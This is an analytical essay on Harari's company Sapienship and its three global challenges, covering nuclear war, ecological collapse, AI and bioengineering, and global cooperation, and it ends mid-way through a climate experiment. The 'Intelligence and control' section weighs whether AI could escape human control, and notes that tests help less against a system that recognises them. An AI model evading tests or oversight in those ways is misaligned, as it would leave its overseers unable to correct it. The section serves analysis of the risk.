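# Sapienship's three global challenges: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption

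## Sapienship and the three challenges it names

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and his husband, Itzik Yahav, founded the company Sapienship in 2019. It produces books, videos and lessons about the problems they think matter most for humanity as a whole. Harari was already one of the world's best-selling historians because of *Sapiens*, his history of the human species, and much of the company's material comes from his books and talks. Its agenda comes from three dangers he often lists: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption, by which he means the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and bioengineering. He considers these the main threats to humanity and believes that no nation can meet any of them alone.

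### The company

Sapienship grew out of the office that managed Harari's publishing and speaking. When the journalist Ian Parker visited the office in Tel Aviv for his New Yorker profile "The Really Big Picture" (2020), it had a staff of twelve, who had begun using the name Sapienship for part of their work in the autumn of 2019. The office was still a for-profit enterprise, though it had taken on some of the ambitions of a think tank.

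Sapienship is a company, not a charity, although it and its founders have given money to good causes. The copyright line on its website in 2022 read "Yahav-Harari Group Ltd.", according to Landl (2022), *Sapienship Herausforderungen* ("Sapienship challenges"), a post on a German-language peace-news site that reproduces the website's text, partly in translation. The Democracy & Culture Foundation, which calls Sapienship a "social impact company", records that Yahav and Harari gave $1 million to the World Health Organization's solidarity fund in 2020. Isherwood's *Sapienship*, a blog post for The Times of Israel, lists donations to Ukraine among the company's initiatives, along with investments in cultured meat and lab-grown milk.

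In 2022 the company said its mission was to clarify the global conversation, draw attention to the most important challenges and support the search for solutions. Its stated aims under each challenge were modest: to "highlight" consequences, "raise awareness" and "explore" ways of influencing the people in charge. By December 2025 the emphasis had moved towards trust. In LabXchange's *Collaborator Spotlight* (2025), an interview on a science-education platform, Sapienship's head of education, Nadav Neuman, described the company as a "content and production company" that wants to build trust and collaboration between people everywhere. Its products include *Unstoppable Us*, an illustrated history series for children, and Sapienship Lab, a free online platform of short lessons and videos.

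### Where the list comes from

The list goes back at least to Harari's *The age of disorder* (July 2017), an essay for the British weekly New Statesman. Harari was writing against the nationalism of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. He argued that ancient tribes merged into nations because they faced problems, such as a flooding river, that no tribe could handle alone, and that nations are now in the same position. He called a common enemy the best way to forge a common identity and said humankind has "three such enemies": nuclear war, climate change and disruptive technology.

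A year later, Harari gave the argument its own chapter in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). Chapter 7, on nationalism, is subtitled "Global problems need global answers". In interviews and articles from that period, he named the same three items but described them differently. He spoke of "our three biggest problems" to National Geographic (2018) and of "three main challenges" in The Irish Times' *Yuval Noah Harari*, and wrote of "three common problems" in The Economist.

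Harari called them "three existential challenges" in his January 2020 speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020). He began by remarking that humanity faces so many issues that it is hard to know what to focus on. Soon after naming the three, he said that nuclear war and ecological collapse were familiar, so he would spend his time on technology. Parker had already noticed Harari's habit of focusing on technology and explained it similarly, saying that his audiences hardly disagree about the other two.

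Because of that habit, the 2017 essay is still the better source for what each item means. In it, Harari presents the avoidance of nuclear war largely as a success. The great powers changed how they dealt with one another, the Cold War ended with little bloodshed, and in 2016 fewer people died from human violence than from obesity, car accidents or suicide. He warns against complacency because the knowledge of how to build the bomb will not go away. The ecological item covers global warming, ocean acidification and the general degradation of ecosystems. The technological item is much more varied, ranging from mass unemployment and surveillance to machine-controlled weapons and an upper caste of biologically enhanced humans.

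Harari also set the third challenge, technological disruption, apart in that essay. Nuclear war and climate change, he wrote, "threaten only the physical survival of humankind", whereas disruptive technologies "might change the very nature of humanity". People could survive the technological revolution but no longer be recognisably human. He added that this makes agreement on the third challenge harder. Everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, but people differ widely on whether to use AI and bioengineering to upgrade themselves.

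Harari's 2017 essay treated the technological danger as different in kind from nuclear war and ecological collapse. By February 2024, he described all three as threats to "the very survival of the human species". In *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge, he said that AI might escape human control within a few years and "either enslave or annihilate us".

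### Changes in wording and order

The challenges on the list have also changed. One version appears in the World Economic Forum's undated speaker profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*. The profile must be fairly early, because it gives the sales of Harari's books as 20 million copies, while the Democracy & Culture Foundation's biography of Yahav gives 30 million.

| Date | Where | The three items, in the order given |
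|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Harari, New Statesman essay | nuclear war, climate change, disruptive technology |
| January 2020 | Harari, Davos speech | nuclear war, ecological collapse, technological disruption |
| Undated, early | World Economic Forum profile | technological disruption, ecological collapse, the nuclear threat |
| August 2022 | Sapienship's website, as copied by Landl | technological disruption, ecological collapse, global war |
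| February 2024 | Harari, Cambridge lecture | ecological collapse, technological disruption, global war |
| December 2025 | Sapienship, interview with LabXchange | artificial intelligence, the climate crisis, peace between nations |

Technology comes last in Harari's own early versions of the list and first in every version that describes Sapienship. The wording also changed from "nuclear" to "global" war, but the new heading was broader than the text beneath it, which on the 2022 website still covered how to stop the arms race and control weapons of mass destruction. Sapienship gave no reason there for the new wording, so any connection with Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February is speculation.

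Harari later made an argument that requires the wider heading. He said in Cambridge that a third world war could doom humanity even if nobody blew the planet up, because countries busy fighting one another would have neither the attention nor the resources to deal with the climate or AI. Matthew Connelly, who directs the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, partly disagreed at the same event. He said a war between the United States and China would do terrible environmental damage but would also shrink the world economy, and that the last real progress on climate change came when Covid shrank it. Harari accepted that the threats may sometimes work against each other.

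In the same discussion, he also said that without nuclear weapons a third world war would almost surely have broken out in the 1950s or 1960s, so that the bomb had been, as of 2024, "one of the best inventions of humankind". He allowed that humanity might still suffer for it. This remark fits awkwardly with the older wording, because someone who holds this view can fear nuclear war as much as ever but has to admit that nuclear weapons have been preventing a conventional world war.

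The 2025 wording is looser again. "Artificial intelligence" leaves out bioengineering, which had been half of the technological item, and "peace between nations" is a hope, where the earlier versions listed a danger. An undated copy of the company's front page, *Focus on our shared humanity*, refers only to "global challenges" and doesn't list three. A phrase in an interview and an unofficial copy of a web page are limited evidence, but the company seems to treat the list as less fixed than it did in 2022.

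### How strict is "existential"?

Scholars of existential risk mostly use the term to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Harari's "existential challenge" is broader, covering threats to survival and also threats to whatever makes people human. The second category can include much that the scholars would leave out, such as the "useless class", his term for people whom automation leaves without economic value or political power. Such a class would be a grave injustice, but later generations could correct it. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, by contrast, would meet the academic definition.

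In the 2017 essay, Harari introduces climate change as a new threat to humanity's existence. He then says he expects it to cause severe economic, political and social problems that "might well destroy the foundations of human prosperity". A few paragraphs later, he describes it as a threat to physical survival. These are different outcomes, because humans can survive the loss of their prosperity or the fall of a civilisation.

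The same slide occurs in the Cambridge lecture, where Harari opens with the survival of the species and soon afterwards warns that ecological thresholds may put "human civilization" at risk of extinction. His evidence is that thousands of species are dying out every year. That is good reason for alarm about ecosystems, but it doesn't show that humans are among the species at risk. Climate change could kill and displace enormous numbers of people, and belong on any list of global problems, without meeting the strict standard. Harari doesn't argue in either text that climate change meets that standard.

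The academic definition is disputed, though, so it can't by itself show that Harari's is sloppy. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk studies, objects that a definition based on lost value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. It proposes studying the risk of extinction or global catastrophe separately from ethical questions, such as which forms of society are good or bad. Harari's old distinction comes close to this. Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone is a question of fact, while whether a species of redesigned humans would be a loss depends on what one values, and he said himself that people disagree about it. He gave up this useful distinction when he later put all three challenges under "survival".

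### Other ways to draw up the list

Other people have tried to reduce the dangers of the century to three and arrived at a different three. Torres (2018), in *Facing disaster*, a survey that the journal Foresight carried in its March 2019 issue, proposes these "Great Challenges":

- environmental degradation, including climate change and the loss of biodiversity;
- the spread of unprecedented destructive power across society through "dual-use" technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
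- algorithms that exceed human intelligence in every cognitive domain and have values at odds with human ones.

The first item matches Harari's, but Torres divides technology into two threats, people misusing a powerful tool and a machine more capable than any human pursuing the wrong aims. The distinction matters in practice because keeping a technology from people who would misuse it does little good if nobody can control it. Harari's single heading covers both threats, along with unemployment, surveillance and inequality, which have no heading in Torres's scheme. Torres also leaves war between states off the list, which is strange given that nine countries have nuclear weapons.

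Harari's grouping also has support within the academic field. Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* names nuclear weapons, environmental breakdown and disruptive technologies as sources of existential risk, which is nearly the same as Harari's list. The comparison with Torres shows how much such a list depends on where one draws the lines between categories, especially around AI.

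Pandemics are the most obvious omission. Harari gave his Davos speech in January 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, and in August 2022 Sapienship's list still had no heading for pandemics. The scheme covers disease only when people cause it. The 2017 essay mentions "deadly new epidemics" as a possible result of bioengineering, and a biological weapon would presumably count among the weapons of mass destruction under "global war".

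One possible defence of this, which neither Harari nor Sapienship offers in setting out the list, is that the list is about dangers humanity has made for itself. That would fit a passage Heroic quotes from the opening of Harari's *Nexus* (2024), where he blames the looming ecological collapse on humanity's misuse of its own power. But if damage to the foundations of prosperity is enough to put climate change on the list, a bad enough natural pandemic should qualify too.

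A wider complaint is that any list of three is selective. In Parker's summary of Harari's view, terrorism, migration, inequality and poverty are "lesser worries, if not distractions". Yet much of the Davos speech concerns inequality, specifically the gap that AI may open between rich and poor countries. Harari concedes part of the point in the introduction to *21 Lessons*, where he writes that a mother raising two children in a Mumbai slum has more urgent problems than global warming. He does not claim that the book is exhaustive. He told Parker that he got the habit of making short lists from his students, who like them.

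Sapienship gives a similar answer. Jim Clarke, a researcher at the company, discussed the three challenges on a podcast for teachers and parents from Art of Problem Solving, an American education company. According to the programme's summary, the three do not cover all the world's problems, but Clarke and his colleagues want to focus public attention on the big issues that affect everyone.

That is a fair reply to anyone who merely wants a longer list. It also partly answers the essayist in New Politics who mocked as vacuous Harari's statement that the big challenges of the century will be global. The statement is vague, but a list that puts AI ahead of terrorism and poverty makes a definite claim that plenty of people would dispute. But Clarke did more than focus attention on the three dangers. He compared them to swords of Damocles and said that removing or reducing them "has to take priority".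 To support giving them priority over other problems, one would need to estimate how likely each danger is, how bad it would be and how much anyone can do about it, then compare those estimates with the same ones for pandemics or poverty. Neither the Davos speech nor the 2017 essay contains such a comparison.

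## What "technological disruption" covers and where AI fits

Technological disruption is the broadest of Harari's three headings. In an interview with Euronews (2019) he warned that AI and biotechnology "could destroy what it means to be human". His Davos speech in January 2020 gave a much fuller account, covering five dangers under this heading. AI has some part in all five, but the AI he had in mind then was much weaker than the kind he worries about now.

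### The dangers in the Davos speech

Harari began with work, saying that automation "will soon eliminate millions upon millions of jobs" and that although new jobs will appear, people may not learn the skills fast enough. His example was a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and has to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher. The driver would then have to change careers again, because Harari expects "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions" and doesn't expect the job market to settle down. People who fail to keep up become what he calls the useless class, meaning useless to the economy and the political system, not to their families and friends. He considers this worse than exploitation, presumably because exploiters need the people they exploit.

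Harari had been more careful in a 2017 article for Nature. He described the rise of a useless class as one of two views, the other being that automation would create many new jobs and greater prosperity for all. He added that preventing all job losses would probably be impossible and undesirable.

At Davos he then extended the inequality to countries. Britain, Japan and a few others industrialised first in the nineteenth century and went on to conquer or exploit most of the world. Harari fears a repeat, with the United States and China leading an AI arms race and most countries far behind. The losers would go bankrupt or become data colonies. He describes two independent ways this could happen. If it becomes cheaper to make textiles or cars in California than in Mexico, poorer countries lose the advantage of cheap labour. The second way, the only one that really depends on data, is that somebody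 in San Francisco or Beijing might hold the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, and so control it without sending soldiers. Harari was still making the general point five years later, as the title of The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025) shows.

Digital dictatorship, the next danger, comes from a government's ability to monitor everyone all the time. Harari described an imaginary North Korea where everybody wears a bracelet that tracks blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. A citizen who claps for the leader while feeling angry would be in the gulag the next day. He told the rich and powerful people in his audience that they wouldn't be safe either, since Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else. A racing heart can come from anger, fear or climbing stairs, so the readings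 could be wrong, but a regime that jailed people because of them would still be a dictatorship.

Harari thinks people in free countries could lose control of their lives too, even without a dictator. Billions of people already let algorithms choose their news, films and purchases. He expects similar systems to decide who gets a job or a loan, and whether the central bank should raise interest rates, for reasons no human brain can follow. He guessed that perhaps 1% of people understood the financial system in 2020 and that within a couple of decades the number would be "exactly zero". This could happen without malice or very advanced AI, as long as people find the algorithms' decisions convenient and generally better than their own.

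The last danger is that governments, corporations and armies might use biotechnology and AI to strengthen the human qualities they need, such as intelligence and discipline, and neglect compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality. The result might be a race of clever, obedient humans with no depth. In 2017 Harari had worried mainly about who would get the upgrades, but here he worried about which qualities these institutions would choose to upgrade.

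### The evidence on jobs

Research published in 2026 partly supports the first of these fears, though mostly for people much younger than the truck driver. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

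The American and French results fit together quite well. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, young people suffer quickly while the total number of employees hardly changes. Harari described a different process, in which the driver loses his job in middle age. The young people in these studies have trouble getting a first job, and they are probably better placed than the driver to learn a new trade. Nobody can test the cascade yet, because that would require workers who had retrained and then lost their new jobs too.

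To become a useless class, people would also have to lose their political power, and unemployed people can still vote. Harari argues in his earlier book *Homo Deus* that modern states valued ordinary people partly because armies and factories needed them. He may be right about the history, but employment figures can't show whether elected governments would stop caring about voters whose labour they no longer needed.

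### Hacking humans

Behind both the digital dictatorship and the transfer of decisions to algorithms is what Harari calls "hacking humans". At Davos he put it as an equation:

B × C × D = AHH!

In Yuval Noah Harari's formula B × C × D = AHH, biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to hack humans. Harari said that someone with enough of all three could understand people better than they understand themselves, then predict and manipulate their feelings, and finally make their decisions for them.

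Harari said this might be the defining equation of life in this century, but it is a slogan. None of its quantities has a unit, and nobody could calculate whether the ability to hack humans had doubled since last year. The multiplication signs do imply that the ability vanishes if any factor is zero. That fits Harari's explanation that the Gestapo and the KGB couldn't hack humans because they had too little of every factor. It also suggests that a country could protect itself by keeping its citizens' data away from everyone, however much computing power its rivals had.

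Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and many then talked with an AI model that was trying to change their minds. The average conversation moved opinion by roughly nine points compared with a control group, and a setup that combined the most persuasive methods moved it by about sixteen. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

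Nine points is a large effect for one conversation, but it falls far short of hacking. Most people kept views fairly close to those they started with. They had also agreed to talk to the machine, and outside an experiment people can end the conversation.

Harari's formula holds up less well than the worry behind it. These models changed people's minds without biometric readings and with almost no personal data, so two of his three factors, biological knowledge and data, can be close to zero for this kind of manipulation. The formula could still hold if data included the huge body of human writing used in training, and biological knowledge included whatever the models learned about people from it. But then keeping your own medical records private would protect you much less than the Davos speech suggests.

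Harari later moved in this direction. In his April 2023 essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he wrote that AI threatened civilisation through its command of words, sounds and images. He kept the verb "hack" but applied it to language, which required no bracelet. The persuasion results fit this version of his argument much better.

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan made a broader attack in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. She accuses Harari of sacrificing science to sensationalism, making serious factual errors and presenting speculation as certain. She argues that his biological forecasts rest on a gene-centred view of evolution that makes living things look far simpler than they are. If she is right, the army that wants to increase discipline and leave out compassion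 may find that it can't adjust these traits so simply. She also recalls his prediction in *Homo Deus*, since undermined by Covid-19, that major epidemics would probably endanger humankind in future only if humans created them.

Harari gives part of an answer in the Davos speech, where he says that his picture of re-engineered humans is "not a prophecy", only a set of possibilities. That caveat covers the biology but not his statement, a few minutes earlier, that some corporations and governments will "soon" be able "to systematically hack all the people". A better defence would be that people should prepare for a terrible outcome before the science is settled. This works well for mass surveillance, which governments can already carry out with phones and cameras, but less well for engineered minds, where the technique may never exist.

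### From "far more primitive AI" to agents

At Davos in 2020, Harari said he wasn't talking about "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans" but about "far more primitive AI" that could still upset the balance between countries. In every danger he described that day, people or institutions cause the harm, or the public drifts into it.

Harari's list of technological threats included machines more intelligent than people from the start, though he left them out at Davos. The first technological threat he mentions in his 2017 New Statesman essay is that AI might surpass human intelligence and "be given control of weapon systems and crucial decisions". In that sentence, humans give AI the control, and he then moves immediately to jobs.

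Harari's warnings about AI taking control returned after ChatGPT. In September 2023 he compared AI to an alien species due in five years, which might cure cancer but would also "take our power to control the world from us" (Fortune, 2023). In the Cambridge lecture of February 2024 he said AI might escape human control within a few years. He sounded calmer that August, when he said in a passage in CleanTechnica (2024) that computers were "not yet powerful enough" to escape control completely or destroy civilisation by themselves. He said the danger came from human failings, such as a paranoid dictator who gives a fallible AI the power to launch nuclear strikes. The February and August statements are compatible, but the August one is much closer to the 2017 essay.

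Sapienship's explainer *AI – The Alien Among Us* seems to belong to this later phase. Its title uses the language Harari was using in 2023, and Sapienship promises solutions "that can help humans survive this revolution". "Survive" is a stronger word than primitive AI and lost jobs would call for. None of this proves when Sapienship wrote the explainer. It was online by March 2026 but could have appeared well before then, and the copy of the company's front page that describes it is undated.

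By 2026 the central idea was that AI is an agent and not a tool. Harari made this the basis of his return to Davos that January, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In an interview with El País, *AI could be a great manipulative psychopath* (2026), he said that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, and that nuclear energy doesn't choose between lighting a city and destroying it. An AI weapon on a drone, however, could decide which building to hit, and might even invent a new weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari writes that everyone could picture nuclear war, whereas AI creates "hundreds of threatening scenarios", many of them hard to imagine.

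Harari's distinction between a tool and an agent is partly right, but it is less clear than his knife example suggests. A landmine also kills without anybody deciding at that moment, yet nobody calls it an agent, because its maker knew what would set it off. AI is new in that its makers often can't predict what it will do. Unpredictability comes in degrees, so being an agent probably does too. A loan-scoring program that applies a fixed rule is not much of an agent, although it is among the Davos dangers. A system that plans and carries out days of work is clearly more of an agent in Harari's sense.

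*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, from the company newsletter of Electe, raises a different objection. It argues that in Harari's own best historical example, people supplied the lie, the demand for it and the means of enforcement. It says AI calls for quick work on "boring, structural fixes" to institutions, and that talk of a new kind of being is a distraction. That warning is useful, because a company whose product causes harm would benefit from the claim that the product made the decision. But a system can act in ways nobody chose while its owners remain responsible for it.

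Harari has added a new danger to the older ones without choosing between them. *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), published in August by the Slovenian weekly Mladina, introduces an interview with him as an explanation of why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. La Nación's *Yuval Noah Harari, sobre los peligros económicos y políticos de la IA* (2026), republished in Argentina from The Economist the same month, summarises his warning as one about trust and "technological despotism".

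### Intelligence and control

The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, also interviewed Harari on film that August. In the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he says that AI will take over within ten years if the race continues at its present pace. He denies that this is inevitable and calls it irresponsible for people like Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, to claim that it is. His main example is again finance, where he says that as people hand over decisions, AI will devise instruments far more complex than bonds, until humans understand the system about as well as cows understand the chequebooks and shares that govern their lives. He made the same prediction at Davos, but with a longer deadline and without AI taking charge.

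The forecast is less certain than it sounds. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked Harari in London on 5 October how much time was left to act, he answered that nobody had any idea, according to the edited conversation in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said humans might fail to control AI because "there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one." Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between humans and AI is likely to be at least as big.

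This is roughly true of species, which is a good reason not to assume that people will stay in charge by default, but it is not a universal rule. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who is at least as worried about AI as Harari, pointed out at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controls its mother. Dull rulers have governed brilliant subjects for much of history. Some parasites, including some with no brain, steer the behaviour of animals with far larger brains.

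The argument also depends on intelligence being a single quantity, on control following from it, and on humans being in the chickens' position. The last assumption seems to me the weakest, and the best reply to Harari is that chickens never had the control over humans that people now have over AI. People build AI and, at least for now, can choose what it learns, test it before releasing it, inspect its thoughts and cut off its power.

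This reply is incomplete. Tests are less useful against a system that can recognise them, and a power switch doesn't help much once hospitals and banks depend on the machine. The exceptions to Harari's rule also don't show a weaker mind holding a much stronger one against its will. The mother obeys the baby because she cares about it, and the brilliant subject obeys the ruler because soldiers about as clever as he is enforce the ruler's orders. So the argument does support a narrower conclusion, that humans shouldn't count on outwitting a superintelligence. They would have to make one whose goals matched theirs, have reliable safeguards in place before it became too capable, or not build it.

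Harari favours restraint with AI. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that in the August interview he said what matters is whether people let AI's greater intelligence turn into political and social control. If his rule about intelligence had no exceptions, people would have little left to decide once such an AI existed, and they would have to choose earlier. In October he placed the choice at that earlier stage. Asked whether AI development should stop or pause, he said he wasn't calling for that and pointed to its possible benefits for hospitals, transport and schools. He said people should use the AI they already have for such purposes and not race to superintelligence, a pursuit he called "ideological, almost religious".

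This position is more moderate than one might expect from his warnings, and it resembles what he wrote in Nature in 2017 about slowing automation without giving up its benefits. The line is hard to draw because the general-purpose models that help a doctor or a teacher are also steps towards more capable ones, and the meaning of "existing AI" changes every few months.

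## Global cooperation as the remedy, and how well the argument holds

Harari's case for global cooperation has hardly changed since his 2017 New Statesman essay. First, the dangers cross borders, so no country, however strong, can keep them out. He asks whether the United States will build a wall against rising oceans. Second, a government that holds back alone makes the full sacrifice while the others carry on, and gains little safety. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each gains by leaving it to the others. Third, ecology, the economy and science are already global while politics is still national, so either those three must become national again or politics must become global. Harari thinks de-globalising ecology and science is impossible and de-globalising the economy would probably be ruinous, so he concludes that politics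 must change.

The conclusion is vaguer than the steps before it, because "globalise politics" could mean anything from a hotline between two presidents to a world parliament. Harari wants something in between. He writes that to avoid a race to the bottom, humankind will "probably need some kind of global identity ...". This is a much stronger claim than that states need treaties and common rules, and the evidence for it is weaker.

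### Three different obstacles

Nuclear war fits the argument least well of the three challenges. A government that expects retaliation has a selfish reason not to attack, so peace doesn't depend on anyone making a sacrifice for humanity. Still, each side fears the other will secretly build more weapons or strike first, and its own preparations look threatening to the other. Harari writes that a global community grew up in the nuclear age because only such a community could restrain the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union had very little common loyalty when they signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972. They were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, and they used satellites to check on each other.

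One country can sometimes act first, too. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later. Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, so the two countries had lost much of their ability to check compliance before the limits expired.

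Climate change fits the argument far better. A country that suffers a twentieth of the world's climate damage gets roughly a twentieth of the benefit of each tonne it cuts, but pays the whole cost. In 2017 Harari thought that an American government that slowed growth to protect the environment would lose the next election, and that a Chinese one would risk revolution. He limited this claim to "present-day technology". Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then, and a government may now want them because they save money or can be exported. The problem is now smaller, but steel, cement and aviation are still expensive to clean up.

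At the UN climate summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than eighty countries asked for a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement didn't contain one. These summits decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most of the others want. The same rule applied to the 2026 summit, which Turkey was to host in Antalya that November.

The obstacle to cooperation on technology is fear that a rival will get there first. Harari argues that an American ban on genetically engineering embryos wouldn't stop North Korean scientists, and that if their work gave North Korea an advantage, the United States would be tempted to break its own ban. A similar breach came to light in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, but a Chinese court sent him to prison and no other government rushed to catch up. Whether a breach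 starts a race seems to depend on how much the winner would gain. Edited babies offer a state almost nothing for decades, whereas AI offers money and military power quite soon, so Harari's argument is much stronger for AI than for embryos.

China and the United States have at least begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to a Voice of America report that month, the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Without a published text, it will be hard to hold either government to the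 agreement.

### The World Cup and its referee

At Davos in 2020, Harari defined globalism as "a commitment to some global rules". He wanted rules to prevent ecological collapse, regulate dangerous technologies and reduce inequality between countries, for example by making sure AI benefits Mexican textile workers as well as American software engineers. He ruled out a global government, the abandonment of national traditions and unlimited immigration. His model was the football World Cup. People are fiercely loyal to their team, but France can't play Croatia unless both accept the same rules.

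In this account, nationalism means loving your compatriots, and since nobody can now protect them without help from foreigners, "good nationalists must be also globalists". Harari acknowledges that the two loyalties can conflict. In his Economist article *We need a post-liberal order now* (2018), he writes that people sometimes have to put the national interest first and sometimes the interests of humankind, much as they choose between work and family.

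The analogy works well for loyalty but poorly for obedience to rules. Fouls happen in front of a referee and dozens of cameras, and a team that rejects the rules can't play, but a country that rejects a treaty on AI can go on building AI. Football's governing body, FIFA, suspended Russia four days after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. By then Russia had vetoed a UN Security Council resolution deploring the invasion.

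An invented example shows how much the referee matters. Two rival countries, A and B, can each develop a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers illustrate how well each country does, and higher is better.

| | B restrains itself | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A develops** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by holding back. If B develops, A gets 2 by developing and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by developing, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore develop and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem.

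Now suppose that a country that develops the technology faces a penalty of 2 with probability p, which lowers the average value of developing by 2p. If the rival restrains itself, developing is now worth 4 − 2p, compared with 3 for restraint. If the rival develops, developing is worth 2 − 2p, compared with 1 for restraint. Restraint is the better choice in both cases once p exceeds one half.

Other countries can punish a cheat only if they catch it and are willing to act. If inspectors would find a secret project 80% of the time, and governments would punish it in 60% of those cases, p is only 0.48 and the agreement fails. A bigger prize makes cheating harder to deter. If developing alone were worth 7, even a certain penalty of 2 wouldn't deter a country that expected its rival to hold back. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world believe in a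 prize of roughly this kind.

Harari describes a slightly different race, in which nobody wants killer robots and every country builds them only because it doesn't trust the others. Suppose this is true, and developing alone is worth 2 instead of 4 because the technology endangers its maker too. A then gets 2 by developing, whatever B does. If A holds back, it gets 3 if B also holds back and 1 if B develops. A should therefore hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, and no penalty is necessary. In this version, Harari is right to emphasize trust so strongly, which he calls the only thing that can prevent such arms races. He hopes that Americans and Chinese will one day trust each other as the French and Germans do.

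But a country bent on winning would also say that it was one of the good guys. Its rivals can't easily tell which kind of race they are in, so they have reason to want inspections either way. Even the French and Germans had them. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and an agency of the Western European Union had the job of checking. The easy trust that Harari admires came after decades of arrangements like this one.

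### Free-riding or a fight at home?

Harari thinks governments hold back on climate action because they are watching one another. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that the important conflict is within countries. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free-riding weak given the theory's influence. In their view, governments adopt climate policies largely regardless of what other countries do. These policies take money and jobs from some people, such as coal miners and oil company owners, and benefit others, and the result depends on which side has more power.

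The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that countries will do too little. Those who stand to lose from climate policy at home also have good reason to complain about free-riders abroad. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would bind the United States without binding developing countries too. The vote appears to support Harari's view, but it may also reflect domestic interests, since the resolution's main sponsor was Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state.

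A cleaner test is to see how people react when another country makes an offer. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions to test whether one government's promise to act if others did would raise public support for ambitious policies abroad. Only unconditional pledges raised support. This counts against the free-riding theory, since a conditional offer means that your own sacrifice will bring about somebody else's. People apparently do care what other countries do, but respond better to an example than to a bargain. The experiments measured public opinion, though, and governments may bargain more self-interestedly than their voters would.

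Harari's essay contains a little of the rival theory about domestic politics, because the American government in his example falls at an election. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, a country could remove much of the obstacle by itself, perhaps by compensating miners or building up industries that profit from clean energy. But Harari would still be right that no country can stop global warming by itself, because that is a matter of physics.

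### When people know where the danger lies

Harari hopes that common dangers will push countries together. Laboratory experiments suggest that this can happen, but depends on knowing where the danger begins. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150, or fifteen chips each. The others knew only that it lay somewhere in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the exact number afterwards.

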